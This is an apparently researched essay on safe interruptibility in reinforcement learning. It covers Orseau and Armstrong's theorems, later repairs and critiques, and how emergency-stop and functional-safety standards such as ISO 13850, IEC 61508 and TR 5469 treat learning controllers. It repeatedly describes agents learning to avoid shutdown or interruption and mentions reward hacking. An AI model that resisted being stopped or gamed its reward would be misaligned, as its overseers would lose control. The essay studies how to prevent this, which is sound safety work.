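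Orseau and Armstrong prove in Theorem 15 that Sarsa is not safely interruptible, even in the weak sense. They first show, in Lemma 16, that interrupted Sarsa converges to the wrong values, namely those that actions have when interruptions continue. On average, each update multiplies the distance between the agent's estimates and these values by at most the discount factor, apart from an error that fades as exploration declines. In the two-state environment, an agent using these values takes b in s₁, and the gap of 0.2 from Theorem 8 returns.

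### Repairing Sarsa

A small change repairs Sarsa. In *Safe Sarsa*, the agent still carries out the forced action, but the algorithm computes the target using an action a′ drawn from the base policy instead, as if nobody had pressed the button. In the two-state environment, an agent forced to take b in s₂ would nearly always draw a for its update, since a has the higher estimate. The target is then 2, the same as in Q-learning.

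By Theorem 17, Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible in the strong sense under the same conditions. Because the algorithm draws a′ from the base policy, θ does not appear in the update, which is the same as in ordinary Sarsa without interruptions. The estimates therefore converge to the values they would reach if nobody interrupted the agent.

Safe Sarsa complicates the division between safe off-policy algorithms and unsafe on-policy ones, because it learns the value of its own base policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, call it Virtual Sarsa and count it as on-policy. They conclude that the objective an algorithm satisfies in the long run predicts how it will respond to interruptions, while the on-policy and off-policy labels do not. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa both converge to the values of an environment in which the agent's chosen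 actions always go ahead.

Langlois and Everitt also generalise the 2016 results beyond interruptions. In their model, the action the agent carries out can differ from the one it selected for any reason, including intervention by a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before deciding whether to intervene. Q-learning still learns as if its actions were never changed, provided it explores enough. However, they point out that such an agent will not learn to avoid damaging itself. If a robot's arm stops responding properly after a collision, its actions no longer match its choices, and the algorithm ignores that mismatch just as it ignores an operator's interruption.

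### An agent for every computable environment

Few real environments are finite and communicating. Orseau and Armstrong therefore ask whether safe interruptibility is possible for an ideal agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the best-known ideal agent of this type. It considers every computable environment, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and plans ahead. But as Lattimore and Hutter report, Orseau showed that AIXI eventually stops exploring and so is not even weakly asymptotically optimal. AIXI is therefore a poor candidate for safe interruptibility.

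Orseau and Armstrong instead use an agent that Lattimore and Hutter designed. It has a list of all deterministic computable environments, and it acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. When a new observation contradicts that environment, the agent moves on to the next one that fits. To explore, it starts a burst of log t random actions with probability 1/t at each step t.

Interruptions can ruin these bursts, because the agent may need to perform a particular sequence of, say, ten actions without interruption to rule out a false environment. If bursts start with probability 1/t, θ has to approach 1 extremely slowly, as 1 − 1/log(log t), to leave enough uninterrupted bursts. Orseau and Armstrong make the bursts more frequent, with a probability of about 1/√t, which allows the faster schedule θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1). They also keep the agent from changing environments between bursts,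 mainly to simplify the proof.

Orseau and Armstrong prove in Theorem 18 that the modified agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense, in the class of all deterministic computable environments. No observation can contradict the true environment, so the agent never goes past it on its list of environments. The agent must therefore settle on some environment after a finite time, though it may not be the true one. Orseau and Armstrong then divide the agent's loss into two parts and show that the average of each tends to zero.

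The first part is the loss from exploring. By step t, the expected number of bursts is roughly √t, and each lasts about log t steps, so the fraction of steps they affect tends to zero.

The second part is the loss from settling on a false environment. Suppose that acting on it cost the agent a noticeable amount on a lasting fraction of steps. Some sequence of actions, of a fixed length τ, would then produce an observation that contradicts it. With |A| possible actions, the chance that the agent starts a burst at step k, that no interruption takes effect for τ steps and that the random actions happen to be the right ones is at least roughly

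(1/√k) × (1/log k)^τ × (1/|A|)^τ

These chances add up to infinity over the steps where the agent is losing reward, so the sequence occurs with probability 1. The agent would then drop the false environment, which contradicts the assumption that the agent had settled on that environment.

This agent plans its actions without taking its interruptions into account. The interruptions are part of the agent, so none of the environments on its list contains them, and it always works out its best actions as if it will be able to carry them out. Orseau and Armstrong offer the theorem as a counterexample to the concern that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown to protect its reward. Yudkowsky objects in *Interruptibility* (2017) that their paper does not cover an agent that foresees an interruption before one has ever happened.

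The agent in Theorem 18 could not be built, because Lattimore and Hutter prove that even weak optimality across this class requires a policy that no computer can run. For any policy that a computer can run, there is a computable environment that predicts each of the agent's actions and rewards it only for taking a different one. They also prove that no policy that always takes the same action after the same history can be strongly optimal across the class. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) report that another ideal agent, Inq, which explores at random according to how much it expects to learn, meets the strong standard for suitable discounting.

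Cohen and colleagues also show that asymptotic optimality can be a dangerous goal. They consider agents that are asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including random ones, and assume that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly maximal reward forever. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, so with probability 1 it will eventually either destroy itself or become incapacitated, meaning that it loses the ability to destroy itself. Where some mistakes can't be undone, the exploration that Orseau and Armstrong's definition depends on may therefore do more harm than any habit of avoiding interruptions.

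### What the paper left open

Orseau and Armstrong end with three open problems, and later research has made some progress on each.

#### Policy search

Q-learning and Sarsa estimate the value of each action and derive a policy from the estimates. *Policy-search* methods adjust the policy directly to earn more reward. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether policy-search methods could easily be made safely interruptible.

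Langlois and Everitt answer part of the question for methods, such as evolution strategies, that try variations on a policy and keep those that earn the most total reward. These methods treat the environment as a black box and use only the reward each policy actually earned. Langlois and Everitt prove that a policy which maximises this reward is optimal for the environment with interruptions included. In the two-state example, such a method would compare 1.8 with at most 1.75 and choose avoidance. The Safe Sarsa repair does not apply here because it replaces a separate term for the next action, and the target has no such term.

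It is less clear whether policy-gradient methods are safely interruptible. These methods estimate which small changes to the policy would increase its reward. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike and colleagues group them with Sarsa as algorithms that are not safely interruptible but can sometimes be made so with a simple modification. They cite Orseau and Armstrong for this claim, but the 2016 paper proves it only for Sarsa and names policy search as an open case.

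#### How fast θ can grow

El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that the slow schedules are designed for the worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt the agent at every step. They suggest that θ could rise faster in practice, because real operators interrupt much less often. A faster rise would make the button more reliable sooner.

In a follow-up paper, *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies*, Armstrong shows that there are limits for at least one type of learner, the off-policy Monte Carlo agent. This agent weights each episode after it ends, giving a high weight to an episode that would have been likely under the policy it is evaluating but was unlikely under the one it followed. Armstrong proves that the agent's estimates converge to the correct values if θ in the nth episode is 1 − 1/log n, but can fail to converge to them if θ is 1 − 1/(n log n).

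His counterexample has two outcomes, with rewards of −1 and −3, which are equally likely under the policy being evaluated, so the correct value is −2. Interruptions nearly always force the −3 outcome. When the agent does reach the −1 outcome, in episode n, that episode receives a weight of n log n, more than all the earlier −3 episodes combined. In one version of the algorithm, the estimate then falls to roughly −log n, which decreases without bound as n grows. In another, it jumps to nearly −1. This happens infinitely often, so neither version converges to −2. The agent experiences every possible episode infinitely often, which would be enough for Q-learning but is not enough here.

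#### Scheduled interruptions

The third problem is interruptions that the agent could know about in advance. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent interrupted every night at 2 a.m. for one hour. Its designers would not want it to resist, but they would want it to prepare, for instance by putting down what it is carrying. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again has no reason to prepare. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that this problem may need a completely different solution.

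In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) adapted the 2016 scheme to drones that navigate by a learned policy, which a remote pilot or a collision-avoidance system may briefly override. They set θ to 1, so every override takes effect. They also added a *termination function*, which gives the probability that control returns to the agent after a given number of steps. In their version, a scheduled interruption is one whose initiation function is concentrated at a chosen moment.

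Conrad and colleagues train the drone with a policy-gradient method and handle overrides much as the Safe Sarsa repair does. When a supervisor chooses the action, that step does not contribute directly to the reward-based change in the policy, so the agent is neither rewarded nor penalised for an action it proposed but did not carry out. However, the *critic*, a second part of the system that estimates future reward, learns from every step, including the overrides. If a manoeuvre tended to lead to overrides that reduced reward, the critic's estimates could still make it look worse, which is the kind of influence that Orseau and Armstrong wanted to remove.

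The drone's policy also receives a signal that a supervisor replaced its previous action. The signal comes only after an override has begun, so the drone cannot use it to prepare for the override, which the agent in the 2 a.m. example would need to do.

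## Would the 2016 scheme pass as an emergency stop?

An assessor testing the 2016 interruption scheme against ISO 13850 would reject it, mainly because the agent may ignore the button while it is learning. Orseau and Armstrong did not design the scheme to meet a machinery standard, but newspapers presented their work as Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. El Mhamdi and colleagues call that description misleading, because "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". They see the hard part as training an agent that does not learn to avoid the switch.

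The table compares the scheme with the clauses of ISO 13850, and its last row with the way IEC 61508 grades a stop.

| Requirement | The 2016 scheme | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A single human action starts the stop (4.1.1.1) | A button press or a digitally signed message can start an interruption, and so can a sensor | Passes, for people with access |
| Available at all times (4.1.1.2) | A press takes effect with probability θ, which may stay below 1 throughout learning | Fails |
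| Overrides all other functions (4.1.1.2) | The interruption policy fully replaces the agent's own policy for that step | Passes when the press takes effect |
| Holds until someone resets it (4.1.1.2) | Each step has a new random draw | Fails |
| Resetting does not restart the machine (4.1.1.2) | The agent's own policy resumes when the interruption signal ends | Designer must add this |
| Back-up to other safeguards (4.1.1.3) | No limit on how often people rely on it | Not covered |
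| Leaves other safety functions effective (4.1.1.4) | No mention of other safety functions | Not covered |
| Stops hazards without creating new ones (4.1.1.5) | Any interruption policy is allowed, even a harmful one | Left to the designer |
| Nobody has to weigh the effects before pressing (4.1.1.6) | The agent does not learn to avoid or seek interruptions | Helps, but is not enough |
| Graded by how rarely it fails (IEC 61508) | Graded by how much reward the agent's policy loses in the limit | Different quantity |

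A designer could fill several of these gaps without changing the theorems, for instance by choosing a sensible interruption policy. The availability failure is harder to fix, because the proofs rely on some presses being ignored.

### How often the agent ignores the button

For the universal agent of Theorem 18, θ is 1 − 1/log(t + 1), where log is the natural logarithm. The chance that the agent ignores a pressed button at step t is therefore 1/log(t + 1). This is about 14% at step 1,000, 7% at step one million and 5% at step one billion. It falls to 1% only near step 10⁴³, which an agent taking a billion steps a second would need roughly 10²⁷ years to reach.

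Nobody can build the universal agent, so its schedule will never apply to a real machine. Q-learning runs on ordinary computers, and its schedule includes a constant, c′, that the designer can choose. At the nth visit to a state, θ is 1 − c′/√n, so the chance that the agent ignores a press is c′/√n. If the designer sets c′ to 0.001, that chance is 0.1% at the first visit and lower at every later one.

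The price is slower learning wherever people press the button often. Suppose a state has two actions, people press the button at every visit, and the interruption always forces the same action. The agent can try the other action only when the interruption fails to take effect. If it does so purely by exploring, and exploration starts at its maximum (c = 1), the chance at the nth visit is

½ × (1/√n) × (0.001/√n) = 0.0005/n

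The expected number of tries after n visits is about 0.0005 × log n. It reaches 1 when log n is about 2,000, or after about e²⁰⁰⁰ visits, a number with 869 digits. The theorem still holds, because the agent would try the action infinitely often given unlimited time, but it gives no guarantee for such a state within the operating life of any real robot.

A larger constant speeds up exploration but makes the button less reliable. With c′ at 0.1, the agent ignores one press in ten at the first visit and takes about 270 million visits to make one exploratory try. With c′ at 1, one try takes about four visits, but the agent is certain to ignore the first press. The number of visits also depends on the agent's starting estimates. An agent that already rates the untried action highest takes it nearly every time an interruption fails, so with c′ at 0.001 it needs about 250,000 visits instead of e²⁰⁰⁰.

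Setting θ to 1 can bring back the avoidance that the scheme is meant to prevent. In the two-state example, people interrupt the agent whenever it is in s₂ and force it to take b. Suppose every press takes effect and a Q-learning agent starts with all its estimates at 0. It never takes a in s₂, so its estimate for that action stays at 0, although the true value is 2. Going to s₂ then appears to be worth at most 1.45, while staying in s₁ is worth 1.8. The agent stays in s₁, just as Sarsa does.

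Readers raised this conflict in a 2016 online discussion of Orseau and Armstrong's paper. A reply on their behalf explained that the agent has to explore enough, "hence we can't set theta=1". A commenter called V_V answered that the agent learns a biased model of the world if θ rises too quickly and is unsafe if θ rises too slowly. V_V concluded that "you can't trust the interruption switch as a failsafe mechanism".

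The universal agent's chance of ignoring a press is too high even for SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level in IEC 61508, until about step 22,000. It then stays in the SIL 1 band until about step 10⁴³. Q-learning with c′ at 0.001 starts in the SIL 2 band and passes into the SIL 4 band after a hundred visits.

This comparison is only an illustration. The SIL bands apply to random hardware failures, but θ is a design choice, so an agent that ignores a press under the 2016 scheme is working as specified. An assessor would treat that behaviour as an error in the specification, however small its probability.

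### Staying stopped

Orseau and Armstrong's scheme samples interruptions independently at each step, so an ignored press matters less than the percentages suggest, but a successful one interrupts the agent for only that step. If a robot makes 100 decisions a second and ignores 7% of draws while the button stays pressed, each missed draw delays the stop by a hundredth of a second, and the chance of five misses in a row is less than one in 500,000. This would be fast enough for many machines.

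After the initial stop, the robot's own policy regains control for about seven steps during each second of the halt. This would make it twitch when a person whose sleeve is caught in a roller needs the robot to stay still.

A small c′ makes lapses rarer but does not eliminate them. If the robot stays in one state while halted, each step counts as another visit, and the expected number of lapses over N steps is about 2c′√N. With c′ at 0.001 and ten steps a second, the robot would be expected to move about twice in a 28-hour halt, or a million steps. ISO allows no such movement, since the stop must hold until someone resets it.

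The designer could instead make one draw per press and hold the result until the reset. A successful press would then halt the robot for as long as necessary, but after a failed press, the button would do nothing until the reset. Drawing once per press therefore concentrates the failures in a few presses instead of spreading them over time, as drawing at each step does. Neither method guarantees a lasting halt while θ is below 1.

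Remembering the press is easier because the initiation function I can depend on the agent's whole history. A designer can keep I at 1 from the press until someone resets the button and then gives a separate start command, which would also satisfy the rule that a reset must not restart the machine. In the proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa, I depends only on the current state, but Orseau and Armstrong explain that this mainly keeps the proofs simple.

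Even after a proper reset, the controller may not be ready to resume. In simulations, Conrad and colleagues found that drones had more collisions after an override ended. These drones used a *recurrent* policy, which keeps a running internal summary of what it has observed. During an override, the summary keeps updating from manoeuvres that did not come from the policy, so it carries less usable information about the task. This alters the drone's actions after the override, which changes its flight path and what it observes next, prolonging the problem. Of three policies redesigned to account for interruptions, the best had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than the standard policy.

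Inspecting a machine before resetting it, as under ISO 13850, would reveal a jammed roller or a damaged guard, but not a degraded internal summary.

### Who may press

On a factory floor, anyone within reach can press the emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong say they want the agent to be interruptible only in the ways its designers specify, not "by anyone at any time", and they mention a digitally signed message as one possible signal. Sending the message could still be a single human action, as clause 4.1.1.1 requires, but a bystander without the signing key could not do it.

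*The Law of Stop*, by the legal scholar Perez (2026), uses the escalator button to show the benefits and limits of open access. Riders need no expertise to recognise the hazard and no permission to press the button. Yet in February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Perez also describes the opposite failure, in which someone presses the button without cause and the sudden stop injures riders.

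A signing key would make the second kind of failure less likely but the first more likely. Machinery engineers have another way to prevent mistaken presses, which ISO defines as a *protective shroud*. This mechanical measure makes the button harder to press by accident, but anyone who means to press it still can.

The case for a key is stronger when an agent is reachable over a network, because an open stop would let anyone halt it from anywhere, whereas a locked building already limits who can reach the button on a lathe. Under *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, developers of an application that needs a high level of protection must show that it has a stop function that overrides everything else and stays active until someone explicitly resets it. If only some people may use the stop, the developers must justify the restriction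 in detail in terms of the risks. A designer could meet that condition with a button beside the robot that anyone can press and a signed message for remote use.

### A cut wire and a perfect score

A system can have a working emergency stop or a safely interruptible learner without having the other. If somebody cuts the wire between the button and the agent, no interruption takes effect, and the agent learns as it would if nobody had pressed the button. Its policy still converges to the best one, and the difference in value that Orseau and Armstrong measure still goes to zero, so the agent remains safely interruptible under their definition even though nobody can interrupt it.

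The warehouse robot is the reverse case. Its stop could have a very low probability of failure on demand, but that figure does not account for what the robot has learned, so neither number can replace the other.

### Keeping the stop and the learner apart

The conflict over θ is sharpest if people interrupt the agent every time it reaches some state. Otherwise, θ can often be 1 from the start. Orseau and Armstrong allow this, since they require θ to reach 1 in the limit "or before, if possible". Langlois and Everitt's convergence theorem for Q-learning does not include θ. It requires only that the agent carry out every action in every state infinitely often.

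The warehouse robot could meet that condition. It rains half the time, so if the robot's state records that it is outdoors but not whether it is raining, I is one half outdoors. With θ at 1, every shutdown takes effect, and the robot still controls its own actions on half of its visits. If it has two actions outdoors and exploration starts at its maximum, exploration would lead it to try each action about once in the first seven visits. With constant presses and c′ at 0.001, the same calculation gave e²⁰⁰⁰ visits.

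Emergency stops should be rare, which favours this solution, but even rare stops can block learning. If the robot went to a doorway twelve times a year and people stopped it each time, those twelve presses would keep it from learning about the doorway. Langlois and Everitt warn that occasional random actions do not guarantee exploration once something else can change the agent's actions. The designer has to check what the robot actually does in each state.

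A designer can also separate stopping the machine from keeping interruptions out of the learning. A hard-wired emergency stop cuts the power without using θ or any learning, and the learning program uses an update rule, such as Q-learning's, that ignores interruptions. The emergency stop can then meet ISO 13850 on its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a similar separation for AI agents, with shutdown and override mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop and that the agent cannot tamper with.

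The relay can be separate from the learner except for one connection, through which it reports each stop. If the relay halts the warehouse robot in the rain without reporting the stop, the program records that it chose to carry a box and earned nothing. Even Q-learning then learns to prefer sorting, as in the original example. Langlois and Everitt note more generally that Q-learning ignores interruptions only if it records the action the machine carried out rather than the one it selected. If the report fails, the robot may learn the wrong thing, but the stop still works.

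Discarding the interrupted steps would be simpler. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this introduces no bias if, given the state and action, the chance of an interruption does not depend on what happens next. People often press an emergency stop because of what they see happening, which violates this condition and brings back the bias that Orseau and Armstrong warned about.

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, proposed a more elaborate separation. Pressing their button halts the physical robot and lets a person steer it by remote control. It also connects the learning program to a simulation of the workplace, where the program continues to act and collect reward. Their scheme doesn't need θ, because the robot always halts and the program can explore in the simulation instead.

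Getting the program back into the robot is harder. Riedl and Harrison make a copy that drives the robot without learning, while the original continues in the simulation. They switch the original back only when the robot reaches a state that gives the highest reward so far, so that the program does not associate the return with a loss. The simulation must also match reality closely enough that the program's observations and results do not change noticeably at the switch. Riedl and Harrison tested the basic idea in simple grid worlds, which are far easier to simulate than a warehouse.

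### What the learner adds to the stop

Safe interruptibility also supports a requirement that machinery engineers already have. Under clause 4.1.1.6, nobody should need to weigh the effects of a stop before pressing the button, and a machine that learns can undermine this without damaging the button. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars and reduces their reward. He does not brake when Bob's car is very close, because he fears a collision, so Bob's car learns to follow closely.

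When snow falls and Adam wants to slow down, his brake works but he is afraid to use it. An assessor who checked the brake before the cars began learning would have found nothing wrong. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm designed for a single agent would not solve the problem, because Bob's car learns from interruptions to Adam's. The example shows why a requirement on the stop should be paired with a requirement on learning. Without the latter, a stop that once met clause 4.1.1.6 can later fail to meet it.

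Some robotics researchers want robots to learn from interruptions rather than ignore them. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study robots for which nobody has specified a reward, so an emergency stop is one of the few signs that something went wrong. Their method gives the robot a reward of −1 for each stop and 0 otherwise. They also show that relying on the stops alone is dangerous, because a simulated lander that people stopped whenever it descended too fast near the ground learned to avoid the ground altogether. Their remedy is to keep the new policy close to an earlier one that already encoded some information about the task.

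Orseau and Armstrong avoid this difficulty by assuming that the designers have already written a correct reward, in which case the learner loses nothing by not learning from stops. If the reward is wrong, though, a stop may be the only evidence of what it left out, and a learner required not to learn from stops would discard that evidence. People can still use it by investigating each stop and correcting the reward themselves.

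### When the stop needs the controller

A separate stop works only if the machine can reach a safe state without the program that the stop is supposed to override. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Siemens engineers Ding, Cui and colleagues describe an emergency-stop system they built around a walking robot that cannot reach a safe state that way. The robot moves small cubes along a conveyor. The stop button sends its signal through a safety-rated controller and a safety-rated wireless link, and the stop holds until an operator acknowledges it.

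In a comparable Siemens system for ordinary machines, the button and the controller together have about 6 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, and two contactors then cut the power. Cutting the power to a walking robot makes it fall, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. The signal is therefore a command to stand still, which the robot's own balancing policy has to carry out. That policy runs on a computer without a safety rating, and nobody has established how often it fails, so Ding and colleagues claim no safety integrity level for the complete stop.

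## How do functional safety standards treat a controller that learns?

Functional safety standards generally keep a learning program out of the safety function and protect people from it with equipment that does not learn. On a conveyor or a wheeled warehouse robot, a hard-wired relay can stop the machine without the learning program. The Siemens walking robot is a hard case because its stop depends on a learned balancing policy.

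### What IEC 61508 says about AI

IEC 61508-3 (2010), the software part of the standard, lists techniques for building safety software and rates each one at each safety integrity level (SIL). Two are relevant to learning. *Artificial intelligence for fault correction* means using AI to predict faults and choose a response. *Dynamic reconfiguration* means moving a system's functions onto the parts that still work after a fault. The standard makes no recommendation for or against either technique at SIL 1, and rates both "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

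"Not recommended" is strong advice against a technique, but Lundteigen explains that developers may still use it if they justify the choice. The ratings apply only to software that carries out safety functions, so they do not restrict the program that runs the machine day to day.

ISO and the IEC addressed machine learning more directly in ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards republished unchanged. The report treats a robot's adjustments to its own neural network during operation as dynamic reconfiguration, and distinguishes them from regular updates that developers manage through a set process. It also notes that the IEC is reviewing both ratings.

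The main reason for caution is that a test result applies to the version engineers tested. If an assessor approves a controller in January and it learns from every shift, by June it may do things nobody has tested. TR 5469 warns that such a system's behaviour "progressively moves away from the rigorously tested" behaviour.

IEC 61508 already requires anyone who modifies a safety system to return to an earlier phase of the lifecycle. TR 5469 suggests planning for this with a *model change protocol*, which sets out what developers will do when the model changes. Such a protocol could work for monthly retraining, but it would be hard to apply to a Q-learning agent, which changes its estimates at every step.

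The European standard for railway software, *Railway Applications*, has a separate entry for AI and machine learning and makes no recommendation for or against them at its lowest integrity grade. A planned amendment would add examples of AI in areas that are not safety-critical, which again keeps AI away from the safety function.

### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how closely they are connected to a safety function. It states in notes below its classification table whether the AI may keep learning during operation.

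| Usage level | Role of the AI | Learning in operation |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | No |
| A2 | Works inside the safety-related system without making decisions automatically, for instance in diagnostics | No |
| B1 | Helps engineers develop a safety function that can make decisions automatically | No |
| B2 | Helps engineers develop a safety function that cannot | No |
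| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | Possible |

A second scale describes how well engineers can verify the technology:

- Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing safety standards, such as a simple linear function whose parameters an engineer set by hand.
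- Class II covers AI for which existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can fill the gap. TR 5469 puts a neural network that interprets a car's camera images in this class.
- Class III covers AI for which no known methods are sufficient.

Class III technology has no accepted route at levels A1 to C. At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes, because safety does not depend on the AI. A neural network that nobody can verify may therefore control a machine, as long as it cannot affect the safety function.

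The table is only an example classification, and a technical report contains no requirements. But Ladkin (2024) points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that courts and other organisations treat such documents as guidance on accepted professional practice, whether or not they are binding.

### Where an online learner fits

Safe interruptibility concerns agents that keep learning while people interrupt them. According to the table, such an agent has to be at level D. An agent whose software is kept away from the emergency stop could still be at level C, because TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the *demand rate*, which is how often the safety system has to act.

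Most programs that control hazardous machinery affect that rate. If a warehouse robot learns to take corners more tightly, people will need to stop it more often, even if its software has no connection to the stop button. That effect would put the robot at level C, where it is not allowed to learn during operation. To claim level D, its designers would have to show that their limits on its behaviour prevent this effect.

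The table therefore has no category for the kind of machine Orseau and Armstrong wrote about, an online learner that affects how often people need the stop. At level D, the agent's response to interruptions should not matter for safety. At the other levels, developers freeze the policy before the machine goes into service.

Freezing the policy stops the robot from learning to avoid interruptions, but it does not remove behaviour learned in training. If engineers repeatedly interrupted a Sarsa agent in the rain and then froze its policy, the robot would arrive at the warehouse already biased towards staying indoors. Orseau and Armstrong's result for fixed policies applies to a policy that is optimal without interruptions, so it does not cover this case. A safely interruptible learning method would still be useful during training, even for a machine that never learns afterwards.

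TR 5469 includes an example of a warehouse robot, a mobile platform that carries materials. The software that plans its route and receives its tasks belongs to an *application domain*. A separate *safety domain* contains the emergency stop, an automatic protective stop and a speed limit. Only the protective stop uses machine learning. A neural network estimates distances from camera images, and conventional software stops the motor if something is too close.

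The example assumes that the application domain is isolated from the safety domain. An assessor examining only the safety domain would therefore not notice if the route-planning software learned to neglect outdoor work, as the robot in the 2016 paper did.

### Limits imposed from outside

Engineers can also limit what a learner does before anyone needs to press a stop button. TR 5469 describes a monitor that hands control to a simpler back-up program or cuts the power when it detects danger from the AI. The monitor has to act early enough for the machine to reach a safe state. A robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop from 2 metres per second, so if the monitor triggers braking only half a metre from a wall, the robot will hit the wall.

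Another method is to leave the AI in control but restrict its commands to a safe range. If the range is too narrow, the limiter largely determines what the machine does, and the AI adds little. For example, a single speed limit that is safe beside a wall would also make a robot move slowly across an empty floor. TR 5469 therefore favours limits that depend on the machine's current state and motion, such as a speed limit that falls as the robot approaches the wall.

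Each time such a supervisor changes a command, it interrupts the learning controller in Orseau and Armstrong's sense. An automatic supervisor may do this far more often than a person presses an emergency stop. A controller that is still learning could come to avoid places where the supervisor tends to intervene, or to rely on the supervisor to brake for it. TR 5469 does not discuss how learning from these interventions might change the controller.

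A human supervisor is another option, though people can also add risks. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't realise there is black ice on the road and takes over because they can't see why the automated car is driving so slowly.

ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021), from the committee also responsible for ISO 13850, explains how to include machine learning in a machinery risk assessment if its designers intend it to act within specific limits. The document does not apply to machine learning "designed to act beyond specified limits that can result in unpredictable effects", or to safety systems that use AI.

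Limits of this kind can rule out some ways of avoiding a stop. For example, a robot that cannot leave a marked area cannot drive off to somewhere nobody can reach its button. But a robot that stays indoors to avoid interruptions remains within almost any limit on speed, force or location, so its designers would have to look for the change in its choices.

### Reward hacking and exploration

Clause 8.4.3 of TR 5469 deals with two problems closely related to safe interruptibility. The first is *reward hacking*, in which an AI system earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. The clause gives the example of a camera system rewarded for detecting people as it sweeps an area. The system learns to follow the people it has found, and may miss a critical event elsewhere.

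TR 5469 offers two remedies. An independent system can check the reward the AI reports, and adapt as the AI finds new ways to exploit the reward function. Developers can also train the reward function separately beforehand, basing it only on the outcome they want.

Neither remedy would necessarily help the warehouse robot in the 2016 paper, because its bias comes from the interruptions. Its reward is accurate, and an independent checker would confirm that.

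The second problem is *safe exploration*. An agent that learns by trial and error may try something dangerous, but if safety rules keep it away from danger, its training data will contain little about what is unsafe. TR 5469 warns against letting a program explore at random while it controls a dangerous process.

That advice conflicts with Orseau and Armstrong's proofs, which require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. A robot arm beside a person cannot safely try every movement at every speed. Its developers could let it explore in a simulation or behind a fence, but the proofs would then cover only what it learned there, and the developers would need other evidence that the results carry over to the factory.

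TR 5469 does not mention learners that avoid or seek shutdown, and it gives no requirements or advice on how a learner should respond to being stopped. The word "interrupts" appears only in an entry on coding standards, where it refers to signals that make a processor pause one task to handle another.

### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin, a system-safety specialist, argues that the architecture in TR 5469 does not fit *adaptive control*, one of the earliest uses of machine learning in safety-critical systems. An adaptive controller adjusts itself to changes in the machine it controls.

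His main example is NASA's NF-15B, a modified fighter jet that flew in the early 2000s. A neural network received the same sensor data as the conventional flight controller and modified the commands to the aircraft's control surfaces. One aim was to let the pilot fly normally after battle damage disabled some of those surfaces.

Ladkin reads TR 5469 as describing an AI system that works like an oracle, where a conventional program queries a model and uses its output. In adaptive control, by contrast, the network's output moves the aircraft, which changes what the sensors measure and therefore what the network receives next. A wrong output can cause harm directly, so any protection has to act between the controller and the control surfaces.

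Part of this criticism concerns wording that differs from the published report. Ladkin quotes a passage about an "algorithm and a model", according to which the algorithm itself has no safety role. The published report describes a model and its parameters, and does not make that claim.

His main point still stands. TR 5469 represents an AI system in three stages: acquiring data, extracting knowledge from it and producing outputs. According to a note, the diagram of these stages leaves out the feedback loops of AI systems that change the real-world situation. The warehouse robot's habit of staying indoors comes from such a loop.

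The NF-15B is also difficult to place in the table of usage levels. Its network could easily affect how often the pilot has to intervene, so level D would be hard to justify. At any other level, the network would have to stop learning before take-off, so it could not adapt to in-flight damage. Cutting its power would not bring the aircraft to a safe state either.

NASA relied on a different kind of outside protection, using human pilots and flying over sparsely populated desert. Ladkin cites NASA engineers who described verifying adaptive controllers by simulating a very large number of flight conditions. He concludes that electrotechnical standards have not adequately addressed the functional safety of these controllers, and that TR 5469 does not change this.

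### Standards in preparation

ISO and the IEC are developing ISO/IEC TS 22440 to succeed TR 5469. As a technical specification, it can contain requirements, which a technical report cannot. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples. The project for the first part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, began in May 2024. The third part has reached the committee draft stage, and its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

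According to BSI, the British standards body, the series is for people who build AI into safety functions. The proposed guidance also covers conventional safety functions that protect people from a system using AI, which is the usual arrangement for a learning controller. Slides from a 2024 event of the automation engineers' society ISA show a planned path from TS 22440 to a European standard listed in the Official Journal, which would give manufacturers a legal incentive to follow it (ISA, 2024).

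The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along, with voting on the software part also closing on 13 November 2026. IEC's summary of the main changes does not mention AI, so it does not show whether the two "not recommended" ratings have changed. The summary mentions guidance on "data driven systems", but in the 2010 edition that phrase refers to software that engineers configure with data, not to machine learning.

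### The case for a segregated stop

The strongest argument for the engineers' approach is that a segregated stop works regardless of what the controller has learned. When a contactor opens, the motor loses power whether the controller is exploring, exploiting a flaw in its reward or acting to avoid being switched off. The assessor can therefore examine the circuit without knowing which of these is happening.

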